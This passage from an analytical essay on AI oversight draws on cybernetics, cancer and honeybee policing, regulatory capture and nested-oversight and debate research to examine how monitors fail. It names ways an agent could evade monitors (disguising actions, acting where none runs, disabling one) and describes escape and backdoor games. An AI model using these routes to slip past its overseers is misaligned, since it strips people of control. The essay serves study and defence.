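Levels can also save time by dividing up a search. Ashby imagined looking for one atom in the visible universe. Checking a million atoms a second would take far too long, but asking each second which half of the remaining universe contains the atom would find it in just over four minutes. Similarly, 21 questions would be enough to find one entry among the 1.2 million on the OpenAI agents' message board. This only works if somebody can answer each question without reading everything in that half. A search for a known password can meet that condition if the entries have an index, but a search for the first sign of deception probably cannot.

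Heylighen and Joslyn's entry on control hierarchy in Principia Cybernetica Web gives the main consideration to weigh against Aulin's law. Signals suffer more noise, corruption and delay as they pass through more levels. If each of three levels passes on 90% of the warnings that reach it, only 73% get to the top. Heylighen and Joslyn therefore advise making a single level as capable as possible before adding another. They explain the fashion for flatter companies by arguing that better education and technology have made each manager a stronger regulator, so a company needs fewer layers of managers.

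### A worked example

Suppose a company places several AI overseers above one agent, and an action goes ahead only if none of them objects. Each overseer catches 60% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, two overseers miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of harmful actions, and three miss 6.4%.

Now suppose that all the overseers share a blind spot covering 10% of harmful actions, but each still catches 60% overall. Each must then catch two-thirds of the other 90%, since 0.6 ÷ 0.9 = 2/3. Three such overseers together miss the whole blind spot and one twenty-seventh of the rest, or 0.10 + 0.90 × (1/3)³ ≈ 13.3% of harmful actions. More levels bring this figure closer to 10% but never below it.

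Each overseer also wrongly flags some harmless actions. If each flags 5% of them and these mistakes are independent, three overseers together flag 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, of the agent's harmless actions.

| Overseers | Harmful actions missed, independent errors | Harmful actions missed, shared blind spot | Harmless actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 5% |
| 2 | 16% | 20% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 13.3% | 14.3% |
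| 5 | 1.0% | 10.4% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 10.0% | 40.1% |

The first row is the worrying one because a single overseer misses 40% in both columns, so a company that measures only its overseers' individual catch rates cannot tell which column applies to it. To find out, it has to test the overseers together on the same actions.

Because harmful actions are rare, false alarms far outnumber the real problems caught. If 100 of 100,000 actions are harmful, three independent overseers catch about 94 of them and flag some 14,250 harmless ones, so reviewers see around 150 false alarms for every real problem. The company could instead block an action only when at least two of the three overseers object. This cuts the false alarm rate to 0.7%, but it also catches only 65% of harmful actions, barely more than one overseer catches alone.

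This example supports Heylighen and Joslyn's advice. One better overseer, with an 80% catch rate and the same 5% false-alarm rate, catches as many harmful actions as two of the weaker overseers with a shared blind spot, and it produces about half as many false alarms.

When a better overseer is not available, one that makes different errors may be enough. Adding a fourth overseer with the same blind spot as the first three reduces the misses from 13.3% to 11.1%. Adding one that also catches only 60%, but whose errors are unrelated to those of the other three, reduces them to 5.3%. In Ashby's terms, the similar overseer adds no variety inside the blind spot, because it fails to make the same distinctions there as the first three.

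The 10% is the share of harmful actions that fall in the blind spot. Training the agent against these overseers may raise that share, because they don't catch the harmful actions that fall there. If it grew to half, the three overseers would miss about 52% of harmful actions, even though they were no worse at detecting those outside the blind spot.

These calculations apply to overseers that all check the same action. The probabilities combine differently in nested oversight, where each trusted model oversees a stronger one that then oversees the next. Only experiments can establish how far real AI overseers share their errors.

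### Cybernetics in recent work on AI

Several papers from 2026 apply these laws to AI directly. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that people who warn of losing control of AI seldom define control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and divide what it takes into four aspects:

- Goal setting: those in control can set goals and change them later.
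- A control loop: they have a working cycle of sensing, decision-making and intervention.
- Requisite variety: they can deal with what gets in the way, which takes speed and reach as well as force.
- Goal alignment: the subsystems they rely on have goals sufficiently aligned with theirs, and with one another's.

Each aspect can fail separately. Sensing may be distorted or delayed, an intervention may come at the wrong moment, and people may be unable to revise a goal that no longer serves them. Chin and colleagues also argue that disruption alone can cause people to lose control, even if no AI gains it.

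This list usefully supplements Ashby, who took the goal and the regulator's obedience for granted. By its criteria, the hospital's grader has a working loop and perhaps enough variety, but fails on alignment. Capture would also be a failure of alignment, and often of sensing. The paper does not draw these comparisons, and because it is conceptual, it does not estimate how often each kind of failure occurs.

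Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) have a more practical aim in *The CASE Framework*, which is to tell companies how to govern large numbers of AI agents. They assign a different discipline to each of four layers: control theory to the single agent, the theory of complex adaptive systems to groups of agents, cybernetics to people supervising agents, and the engineering of large computer services to the whole fleet.

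The supervisory layer in CASE relies on the work of Stafford Beer, a British management theorist who turned Ashby's law into a plan for organisations called the viable system model. Managers have less variety than the organisation beneath them, so each layer has to reduce the variety coming up, for example with a monthly sales total, and amplify the effect of decisions going down, for example with a standing rule for all staff. Beer also wanted every working unit to contain the whole regulatory structure in miniature, so that it could settle most problems itself. In CASE, each team supervises the agents it owns, within limits set by the company.

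Beer's other device was the algedonic channel (from the Greek words for pain and pleasure), an alarm that bypasses the management layers and reaches the person responsible unfiltered. Telukunta and colleagues would use it for a class of severe alerts that page an accountable executive. This is a sensible way to deal with the noise and delay that extra levels add, provided few alerts qualify. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the executive would get over 3,000 false alarms a day from the 67,000 daily sessions of OpenAI's coding agents.

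The framework's central condition is an inequality:

V(human) × G ≥ V(agents)

V is variety and G is the gain from tools such as automatic triage, summaries and AI-assisted supervision. The condition must hold at the busiest time, not just on average. As a rough example, thirty people spending ten minutes per session can read about 1,440 sessions in a working day, so they would need a gain of about 47 to cover 67,000.

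This helps in planning staff numbers, but a triage model that passes on one session in 47 achieves the required gain whether it selects dangerous sessions or routine ones. The human supervisors are relying on an AI overseer to make that selection, and G contains no term for its errors.

A companion formula in the paper requires that H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O), where A is the agents' behaviour and O is the oversight system. With the usual meaning of the symbols, the right-hand side is the information O carries about A, which can never exceed H(O). This is a worse problem, because the condition then holds for every overseer, including one that ignores the agents completely.

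Telukunta and colleagues also conclude that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically", because the variety of agents' behaviour grows with their number and their tools while human variety stays fixed. This is close to the common misreading of Ashby. They define the relevant behaviour as behaviour that requires regulation, but give no reason to think it grows as fast as the agents' behaviour overall. Unaided people may well be unable to cope, as the session figures suggest, but Ashby's law alone does not prove it.

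Their better observation is that the easier a company makes it to launch agents, the sooner it has more than it can oversee, because possible pairs multiply faster than agents do. Ten agents can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. This resembles Turchin's branching growth, except that here the growth comes from easier deployment and may undermine control.

The paper reports three empirical studies, all of public documents. In the first, 84% of 62 recorded failures of AI agents mainly concerned the control of a single agent, and 82% involved at least one further layer of control. In the second, none of 22 commercial and open-source tools fully covered interactions between agents. In the third, all 35 company deployments scored in the lowest band of the paper's own maturity scale, partly because the scoring counted a safeguard as absent if nobody had described it publicly.

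The studies report two advance predictions that turned out to be wrong. The first was that a substantial share of failures would lie mainly in group behaviour or human supervision, but only 15% did. The second was that supervision would be the weakest layer in most deployments, but the weakest was the governance of groups of agents. The studies describe which safeguards exist and what went wrong without them, but they do not test whether a direct alarm or a higher gain would have prevented those failures.

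The way the authors checked their coding of the incidents is relevant to overseers with shared errors. AI models did the initial coding, and the authors first checked it by giving one model two differently worded prompts. The answers differed on 16 of 363 items. When they gave one of the prompts to a model from another company, there were 32 disagreements. The authors acknowledge that one model's answers to two prompts are correlated, so the first check mainly showed that the wording mattered little.

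In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) focus on designing the agents themselves. Their "agent cybernetics" maps six classical laws onto six design principles. For example, an agent should have a fast inner loop that keeps it on its current task, and a slow outer loop that revises the task, or asks a person, when the inner loop keeps failing. It should also watch its own reasoning for problems such as endless repetition. For reliability, they recommend redundant verifiers, arguing that a group of models can have more variety than any one of them. The worked example supports this only for verifiers whose errors differ, and they list avoiding "redundant overlap" as an open question.

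Their strong version of requisite variety requires both an agent's responses and its internal states to match the variety of its environment. It leaves out buffering and the fact that one response can handle many disturbances. If the requirement is taken literally, no agent could meet it in an environment as varied as the internet, yet agents complete tasks there every day.

Wang and colleagues do make one testable claim about oversight. They treat the reward model, which scores another model's outputs during training, as a second-order regulator, and they argue that its accuracy limits how far the trained model can improve. Money spent on better reward models should therefore bring larger returns than the same amount spent on scaling up the model being trained. A fair test would split the same budget between the two in different proportions and have people judge the results, because the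 reward model's own scores would favour whatever it already rewards. Wang and colleagues present the claim as part of a research agenda. None of the three papers compares overseers built on its principles with overseers built without them.

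## How organisms and institutions keep their parts in line

Ashby's mathematics assumes that a regulator works for whoever sets its goal, but in real hierarchies this is often false. Cells, insects, inspectors and office workers can all gain by neglecting their work, yet many of the hierarchies they belong to have lasted.

Heylighen and Campbell argue that parts are hard to keep in line partly because trial and error finds what suits a part long before it finds what suits the whole. A part that can act in two ways has only two options to try, but ten such parts have 1,024 combinations. In a forest, one of their examples, a tree that grows taller takes light from its neighbours, which then grow taller too, until they all get about as much light as before and are more likely to blow down.

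By the same reasoning, a model in training changes faster than the people who chose its overseer can respond. The training algorithm adjusts the model after every batch of scored answers, but the company may discover a weakness in the overseer only when something goes visibly wrong. By then the model may have adapted to that weakness over thousands of rounds, which is one way an overseer can be captured.

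Heylighen and Campbell also describe how loyalty can lead to capture. People who work side by side are well placed to monitor each other because they know who is doing a poor job, but in both capitalist and socialist factories they tend to cover up for each other and feel morally right in doing so. Scientists similarly ostracise whistle-blowers, even though fellow workers uncover most frauds. Heylighen and Campbell suggest making minority reports compulsory, so that raising a doubt no longer looks disloyal. A company could try this with AI analysts like those in the Hugging Face investigation, by having each one write the case against an agent before summarising what the agent did.

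### Four social controls

Heylighen and Campbell discuss four ways human societies restrain their members. Each has a rough counterpart in AI.

Mutual monitoring works in small groups, where members see what the others do and punish offenders, for instance by shunning them. It weakens once the group is too large for everyone to be in contact. The nearest AI equivalent is a team of agents that review one another's work.

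Internalised restraint keeps people in line when nobody is watching. In ancient states, it came from a belief that gods would reward or punish people after death. This kind of restraint weakens as a society's beliefs diversify. Safety training has a similar purpose for AI models, because its effects persist whether or not a monitor is running.

Legal control, with its written rules and specialist enforcers, comes closest to a control level in the cybernetic sense. Heylighen and Campbell thought it too expensive to rely on alone, because "you cannot put a policeman next to every citizen". A company can come much closer to that with AI agents by running a monitor beside each one. Monitoring does not fix the other weakness of legal control, which is that a rule's meaning depends on the situation. People who read rules literally find loopholes that the writers never imagined, and the writers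 respond with longer rules.

Markets curb greed without a central authority by making it unprofitable to ask for more than others do. But the balance between supply and demand shifts, so a market has no fixed standard to return to. Similarly, if a company kept whichever monitors drew the fewest customer complaints, its safety standard would shift with what customers tolerated.

Beliefs can also change without benefiting anyone. Heylighen and Campbell call this memetic drift, after "meme", a belief or habit that people copy from one another. Members of a small group tend to adopt the majority view, and if the view has no practical consequences, they settle on one by chance. In a large society, groups that talk mostly among themselves develop different beliefs, which the members of each group keep confirming for one another.

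An overseer and the model it trains can resemble such a group, with the principal outside it. The comparison is inexact, because memetic drift in small groups starts from chance, whereas the hospital's grader slightly favored confident prose. Over many rounds, the effects of a consistent preference add up while random changes partly cancel out, so drift between two models could go further than memetic drift.

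### Bodies and cancer

The cells of a human body cooperate far more closely than the members of a society, largely because they all descend from one fertilised egg. *Multicellularity in animals* (Howe, Rink and colleagues, 2022) explains that cells with identical genes have no evolutionary reason to compete with each other, since a gene spreads equally well whichever of them passes it on. Mutations disturb this by making some cells genetically different. But if the next generation also starts from a single cell, a mutation ends up in every cell of the offspring or in none. Offspring that grow from a selfish mutant cell therefore have no cooperative cells for the selfish ones to exploit, and they do badly.

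As a second safeguard, many animals set aside the germ line, the cells that will produce eggs and sperm, early in development. The roundworm *C. elegans* does this after only four rounds of cell division. Mutations in its other cells die with the worm, so they cannot build up over generations.

It is less clear how much these safeguards matter. Many animals lack one or both. Some flatworms, for example, reproduce only by splitting in two, and laboratories have kept them for decades in apparent good health. *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* (Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin, 2024) compared 129 lineages of plants, animals, fungi and algae. Lineages that set the germ line aside early had more cell types, but this pattern disappeared without the animals. It could also reflect more flexible development rather than less conflict. Starting every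 generation from a single cell made no detectable difference to the number of cells or cell types, perhaps because doing so occasionally is enough.

Cancer is a failure of control within a single body. Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015), in *Cancer across the tree of life*, define cellular cheating as a breakdown of shared rules that gives the cheating cell an advantage, without implying that the cell has a strategy. A healthy cell divides, stops dividing or dies in response to signals from the rest of the body, while a cancer cell keeps dividing regardless of them. The immune response normally removes intruders, but in cancer it often promotes the tumour's growth through inflammation. This is a biological form of capture, in which the overseer benefits what it should control. Cancer cells can also cooperate with each other, according to Maley, Boddy and colleagues (2025) in *Multicellular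 cooperation and the hallmarks of cancer*. For example, they can break away in clusters that appear to spread more successfully.

Most tumours die with their host, so they cannot improve from one host to the next. For this reason, Howe and colleagues in 2022 saw "no cleverness" in the way cancers arise, and expected them wherever the body's defences are weakest. The exceptions are cancers that pass between dogs, Tasmanian devils or clams, which have adaptations for avoiding their hosts' defences. Similarly, if an AI agent slips past a monitor and its method is lost when the session ends, the next agent has to find it again. But if the session is added to the next version's training data as an example of success, evasion can improve from one version to the next.

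### How honeybees police each other

A honeybee colony is harder to hold together than a body, because its workers are not clones. The queen mates with about ten males, so relatedness among workers is only about 0.3, on a scale where clones score 1. Workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. In a large colony without policing, the model that Ratnieks and Wenseleers present in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond* puts the share of workers that would lay eggs at:

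(1 − r)/(1 + r)

Here r is the relatedness among workers. When r is 0.3, the formula gives 54%. In colonies that have lost their queen, policing stops and about 40% of the workers lay eggs, which is fairly close to that figure. In colonies with a queen, only 0.01% to 0.1% do.

Worker bees police one another by removing eggs that other workers lay. In the 1989 experiment that revealed this, described in lecture slides from the University of Sussex, researchers moved queen-laid and worker-laid eggs into another colony's comb. An hour later, the bees there had removed the worker-laid eggs and left the queen-laid ones.

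In *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, Visscher (1996) measured how often workers cheat by laying their own eggs, using an enzyme that differed between the queen and most of her workers. He collected about 1,950 newly laid male eggs from four colonies. Among eggs up to two hours old, about 2% could not have been the queen's, and among those collected after a night, only 0.26%. In a separate test, the number of worker-laid eggs halved roughly every 27 minutes. From these results, he estimated that workers lay about 7% of male eggs, with a plausible range of 4% to 14%. About 0.01% of workers lay these eggs, or three or four bees in a colony of 30,000 to 40,000.

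Fewer than one in 100 of these worker-laid eggs develops, and only about one adult male in 1,000 is a worker's son. Someone who counted only the adults would conclude that workers rarely try to reproduce. A company that counts only the harm its agents cause could make the same mistake, because a low figure may mean either that agents seldom misbehave or that monitors stop them nearly every time. In the second case, removing the monitors would lead to far more harm.

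Policing also deters workers from laying eggs. Ratnieks and Wenseleers report that, across ten species of wasps and bees, fewer workers lay eggs where nestmates destroy them more reliably. Honeybee workers benefit from policing because they are more closely related to the queen's sons than to the sons of most other workers. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) puts more weight on the colony's efficiency. In either case, selection has favoured workers that police well. An AI overseer has no such stake in its verdicts unless training creates one.

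Some worker bees get around the policing of their eggs. Certain Cape honeybee workers lay eggs that escape removal, possibly because they chemically resemble the queen's. Workers of two Asian species lay eggs in other colonies that have no queen and therefore no policing. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill the queen, who does the policing in their nests. An AI agent might likewise disguise its actions, work where no monitor is running, or disable the monitor, so a test of the monitor should include all three.

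Bees also show that acting late wastes resources. Honeybee workers determine which larvae become queens by controlling their food, and only about 0.01% do. In the stingless bee *Melipona*, future queens and workers grow up in identical closed cells, where adult workers cannot control their diet. Up to 20% of the females become queens, and the workers then kill the surplus. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, honeybees rely on control, whereas *Melipona* workers respond to the excess only after the colony has used resources to raise it.

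### Regulators and auditors

Unlike a policing bee, which gains by doing its job, a human regulator may gain more by neglecting it. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A government can do things for an industry that no firm can do for itself, such as keeping out competitors or fixing prices. Each firm stands to gain a lot, so the industry organises to get this help. The cost to each member of the public is too small to be worth investigating, and politicians supply the regulation in return for votes and money.

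Stigler pointed out that America's Civil Aeronautics Board had allowed no new major airlines since its creation in 1938. He also found that in the early 1930s, American states tended to set higher weight limits for trucks where many farmers used them, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so competed less with trucks. This pattern fits his theory, although a comparison between states cannot rule out other explanations.

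A similar imbalance can push a company towards lenient monitors, even though the overseen model does not lobby anyone. The company's engineers notice every false alarm that interrupts their agent, while the people harmed by an offence the monitor missed may never learn of it.

A field experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, tested whether changing such incentives makes overseers more honest. Plants with a high potential for pollution had to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants over two years. They randomly selected 233 of them for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

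- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the measurements, in what the paper calls back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

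The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the plants' emissions vary), mainly because the worst polluters cut their emissions. The auditors could not punish anyone, but the regulator could, and it now had better information. The auditors and the regulator therefore formed a single control level.

Because assignment was random, this is the best evidence here that an overseer's independence affects the behaviour of what it oversees. The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment does not show which mattered most. The package would also be hard to copy for AI. A developer could let an outside body choose the auditor and score its reports against back-checks, but the back-checks in Gujarat used instruments that measure chimney emissions, while a back-check of a long transcript relies on another reader.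 Manheim and Homewood note that further review can correct a reviewer's slips but cannot make up for a lack of the understanding needed to find a given kind of failure.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

No long process of selection has tested AI oversight. Heylighen and Campbell argue that the controls in insect nests stay well adjusted because whole nests survive or fail. Selection among companies is weaker, partly because firms often hire executives for changes they made elsewhere that nobody has yet had time to evaluate. AI oversight has a similar problem, since a company may replace both the agent and its monitor within months, before the pair has a long enough record to judge.

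In other respects AI overseers are easier to manage. The researchers in Gujarat could change only the auditors' circumstances, whereas a company can retrain an AI auditor, test it on thousands of planted offences or delete it. The company can also imitate the body's safeguards. If the hospital trained every new grader from the same original model, on summaries that doctors had marked, errors from earlier rounds could not accumulate in the grader, much as a single-cell start and a separate germ line prevent mutations from accumulating. Training each grader on the writer's best-scoring work instead would be like letting mutations from anywhere in the body into the eggs. But the same control also lets a company weaken a monitor in an afternoon to meet a deadline.

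Institutions also depend on the people in them having roughly comparable abilities. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that legislatures can delegate power to bodies such as central banks because they can monitor those bodies, assess their performance and take the power back. If a body were vastly more capable than those who delegated power to it, normally independent checks would weaken together, since each depends on the same capacity for oversight. The argument is conceptual and concerns a superintelligent AI with authority to govern, but the same problem could affect several AI overseers that are all much weaker than the agent they oversee.

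The last difference is that an overseer and the system it oversees may be copies of one model. In an institution, this would look like a conflict of interest. Biology suggests instead that a shared origin aligns interests. *The resolution of evolutionary conflicts within species* distinguishes "fraternal" transitions, which join related parts, from "egalitarian" ones, which join unrelated parts, and counts multicellular bodies among the fraternal. The honeybee formula is consistent with this, since it predicts that when relatedness (r) is 1, no worker lays eggs and policing is unnecessary.

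This argument is sound for cells but much weaker for AI. The cells of a body have a common interest because their genes reach the next generation only through that body. Nothing comparable links the success of two copies of a model. One copy may have instructions to finish a task quickly and the other to find faults in the work, and further training can change either of them, much as a mutation changes a cell. Even in biology, near-identical genes do not always prevent conflict. In the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum*, separate cells gather to form a stalk topped with spores, and only the spores reproduce. Relatedness within these groups averages 0.98, yet selfish cells that are more likely to become spores can still spread.

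Two copies of a model could agree perfectly with each other and still disagree with their principal. A beehive, unlike a body, has an outside principal, the beekeeper, who usually wants the bees to stay. Yet even a colony with flawless policing sends out swarms, each taking a queen and thousands of workers. If two copies of a model have an aim that their principal does not share, their common origin makes the overseer less likely to object. They may also miss the same mistakes, and AI judges may favour the work of similar models. A shared origin could therefore reduce conflict between an overseer and its agent while making capture and drift harder to notice.

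## Mathematical models of chains of AI overseers

The models AI developers most need to check may be far stronger than any overseer they trust. One proposed solution is nested oversight, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one, and so on up to the model the developers want to use.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely such a chain is to succeed. They noted that American regulators set numerical limits for other dangerous technologies, such as less than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation, whereas most earlier guarantees for nested oversight included no numbers.

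### Ratings for overseers and their opponents

The estimate uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Only the difference between two players' ratings matters. If the overseer has rating G and the model it oversees has rating H, the overseer's chance of winning is:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer wins half the time against an opponent with an equal rating, 24% of the time against one rated 200 points higher, and 9.1% of the time against one rated 400 points higher.

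Engels and colleagues gave each model two ratings in every game, one as the overseer and one as the model trying to defeat oversight, because the two roles require different skills. They had the models play each other in both roles and fitted the ratings to the results. They measured general ability with a third rating, taken from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of different models.

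They then proposed a three-phase curve relating general ability to skill at a task. Below some level of general ability, a model cannot do the task at all, as a toddler cannot play chess, and a little more ability makes no difference. Above that level, the task rating rises in a straight line. Eventually it levels off, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. The models also wrote programs that played a simple counting game against each other, and the results roughly followed this curve.

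The slope of the middle phase matters most. A slope of 1 means that every 100 points gained in general ability add 100 points at the task. As both sides improve, oversight gets easier if the overseers have the steeper slope and harder if their opponents do.

Engels and colleagues measured these slopes in four games:

- Mafia: villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly killing them.
- Debate: a judge decides which of two debaters is right.
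- Backdoor Code: a reviewer looks for a hidden flaw that another model has put into a program.
- Wargames: a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company.

In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better overseers but hardly better opponents. In Mafia, both roles improved, but overseers improved faster. The results for Backdoor Code were worrying because general ability helped the attackers much more than the reviewers, although the reviewers started ahead. Stronger attackers did better because they more often wrote a backdoor that worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the reviewer.

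### What happens when a chain gets longer

A chain holds only if the overseer wins at every step, so its chance of success over n steps is a product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

An extra step narrows the gap each overseer has to bridge, which raises every p, but it also adds another p to the product. Suppose both slopes are 1 and the final model is 400 points above the starting overseer in general ability. The result then depends on the task gap, the final model's task rating minus the starting overseer's.

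If the task gap is 0, a single step is an even match. With two steps, the starting overseer faces a model only 200 points above it in general ability, and that model's task rating is 200 points below the overseer's, so the overseer wins 76% of the time. The newly trusted model then has the same advantage over the final one, so the chain succeeds 0.7597² = 57.7% of the time. Adding a third step raises the success rate at each step to 82.3% but lowers the success rate of the whole chain to 55.7%.

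| Steps | Each step, task gap 0 | Whole chain, task gap 0 | Each step, task gap 400 | Whole chain, task gap 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 76.0% | 57.7% | 24.0% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 82.3% | 55.7% | 31.7% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 86.3% | 47.9% | 38.7% | 0.9% |

With a task gap of 0, the task favours overseers so strongly that an overseer would beat a model of equal general ability 91% of the time. Short steps let each overseer use that advantage. With a task gap of 400, models of equal general ability are evenly matched, so an overseer wins at most half the time even at the shortest step, and adding steps only adds more chances to fail.

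Engels and colleagues found much the same boundary when they varied both gaps. With slopes of 1, dividing the gap into several steps can help if overseers tend to beat opponents of equal ability. Otherwise, one step appears to be best. The ideal number of steps grows with the general gap. For tasks that favour overseers very heavily, that number approaches 0.0058 times the general gap, which is about two steps for 400 points and nine for 1,500.

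Engels and colleagues calculated the chance of success in their own games at a general gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps for each game. It was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The Debate figure is barely above chance, since a judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time, whereas a random overseer almost never wins the other games.

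In Wargames, opponents barely improved with general ability, so weak ones were nearly as good at escaping as strong ones. Shorter steps therefore help little, because the starting monitor faces almost the same difficulty at its first step however close its opponent is in general ability. Monitors did improve with general ability, but this does not help if the chain fails at that first step.

These percentages are a poor guide to present systems. The tests took place between February and April 2025, and the strongest model tested was a version of GPT-4o. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so the researchers could not observe a 400-point gap. They instead extended the fitted lines, assuming that neither side levels off.

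They also measured only single steps and calculated the results for chains from these, assuming that the steps are independent. In practice one step could affect the next, which could make errors grow or shrink. Their adversaries were ordinary models instructed to behave badly, because many of the models were proprietary and could not be retrained. A model that had learned to evade oversight over many rounds of training might behave quite differently. These measurements affect only the numbers that go into the product formula, not the formula itself.

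Even if a chain of overseers usually works, the risk of losing control accumulates with repeated use. Engels and colleagues consider developers who go through the whole process at regular intervals and permanently lose control after a single failure. With a 10% chance of failure each time, the developers would have a less than even chance of still being in control after seven rounds. With a 1% chance, it would take 69 rounds to reach that point.

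### Filters and chains of trust

Under Aulin's law of requisite hierarchy, weaker regulators need more levels of control. This seems to conflict with a model in which adding a second level can make things worse, but most of the conflict disappears once we specify how many of the levels have to succeed.

In a stack of filters, any overseer can stop an action, so a fault gets through only if every filter misses it. Three independent filters that each catch 60% of faults together miss only 0.4³ = 6.4%. In a chain of trust, each overseer checks a different model, and the chain fails if any step fails. A chain of three independent steps that each succeed 60% of the time succeeds only 0.6³ = 21.6% of the time.

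Aulin's law fits filters, where each level removes some of the disturbance left by the others. In a chain, by contrast, only the last overseer checks the final model, and the earlier steps serve to make that overseer trustworthy. The usual objection to extra levels, that warnings get lost on their way to the top, applies to chains, because a warning has to get through every level.

Engels and colleagues' model still differs from Aulin's account on a smaller point. An overseer that is weak in *general* ability needs more steps in the model, as Aulin would expect, provided that the task favours overseers, but an overseer that is weak at the task itself needs fewer. Aulin did allow that hierarchy compensates for weakness only to a certain extent. This covers a chain that works best with two steps and worse with three, but not really one that works worse with two steps than with one.

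A company can combine the two arrangements by placing several filters at each step of a chain. In the example with a task gap of 0, suppose two overseers with unrelated errors check every model and either can reject it. The three-step chain would then succeed 90.9% of the time instead of 55.7%. Blind spots shared by the two overseers would reduce this gain, and two overseers would also reject more harmless models than one would.

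A failure also has more lasting effects in a chain than in a stack of filters. If a harmful action gets past the filters, the same overseers can still check the next action. If an untrustworthy model passes a step in a chain, it becomes the overseer of the next model, and its approval provides no assurance. This is capture, and there may be no later overseer able to detect it. Drift is harder to represent because every game in the mathematical model ends in a win or a loss. An overseer that approves a successor whose aims are *nearly* right counts as winning, even if ten such approvals in a row would take the chain far from what its principal wanted.

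### What the guarantees for debate prove

Debate helps a weak judge differently, by having strong models check each other. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two models to argue before a human judge in a zero-sum game. Its central claim was that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

They showed how this could work with a problem about prime numbers. Suppose Alice, one of the debaters, states how many primes there are below a billion. The judge cannot count them, so Alice must also say how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob, the other debater, points out a wrong one. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After about 30 rounds, the dispute is over a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime.

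Irving and colleagues proved more generally that, with perfect play, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory but may take an astronomical amount of time. A polynomial amount grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A judge who just checks one model's answer can settle only problems whose answers can be verified in polynomial time, which most experts believe to be a much smaller class.

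The proof gives the debaters unlimited computing power and replaces the human judge with an algorithm, and Irving and colleagues presented it as an analogy. They also worried that training might be unstable. Two debaters might both become honest, lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then have no defence when one of them starts lying again. This control level would decay because it had worked, much like Ashby's regulator, which gets less information the better it performs.

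Limited computing power causes a more basic difficulty, which the AI researcher Beth Barnes described in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a number that is the product of two huge primes. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that she is lying. To refute her, her opponent, Bob, needs to challenge a range that contains a factor, but he cannot find the factors in any reasonable time.

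One way around this problem, proposed in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), is to make Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. An honest debater can then win with a feasible amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgments stays fixed however long the argument is. But the full argument may be enormous. For a large change to a program, it would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

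Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 proposal, avoids this problem by no longer requiring Bob to find the lie. Bob gives a probability to each of Alice's sub-claims, and Alice scores by pointing out where a probability is too high or too low. Suppose she has hidden one false claim among ten so well that she cannot find it either. Bob can give each claim a one in ten chance of being false, and Alice can then find almost no errors in his probabilities to point out. Bob needs an amount of computation comparable to Alice's, though it rises steeply with the number of sub-claims at each level.

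This guarantee requires stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims must not greatly change the conclusion. If the only available argument for a true answer is unstable, the honest side loses, so the method errs towards rejecting good answers. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, and its main theorem contained an error that three of the researchers later found and fixed.

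Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, have since proved a stronger result with a simpler method. Suppose Alice argues that most papers in a field support a certain assumption by claiming that two-thirds of them do. If no majority really supports it, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she counted as supporting it. If Bob checks one of the papers she counted, chosen at random, he has at least a one in four chance of finding one she misdescribed. If she instead claims a bare majority of 50 out of 99 papers, a single misdescribed paper could decide the matter, and Bob wins by showing that her argument is too sensitive.

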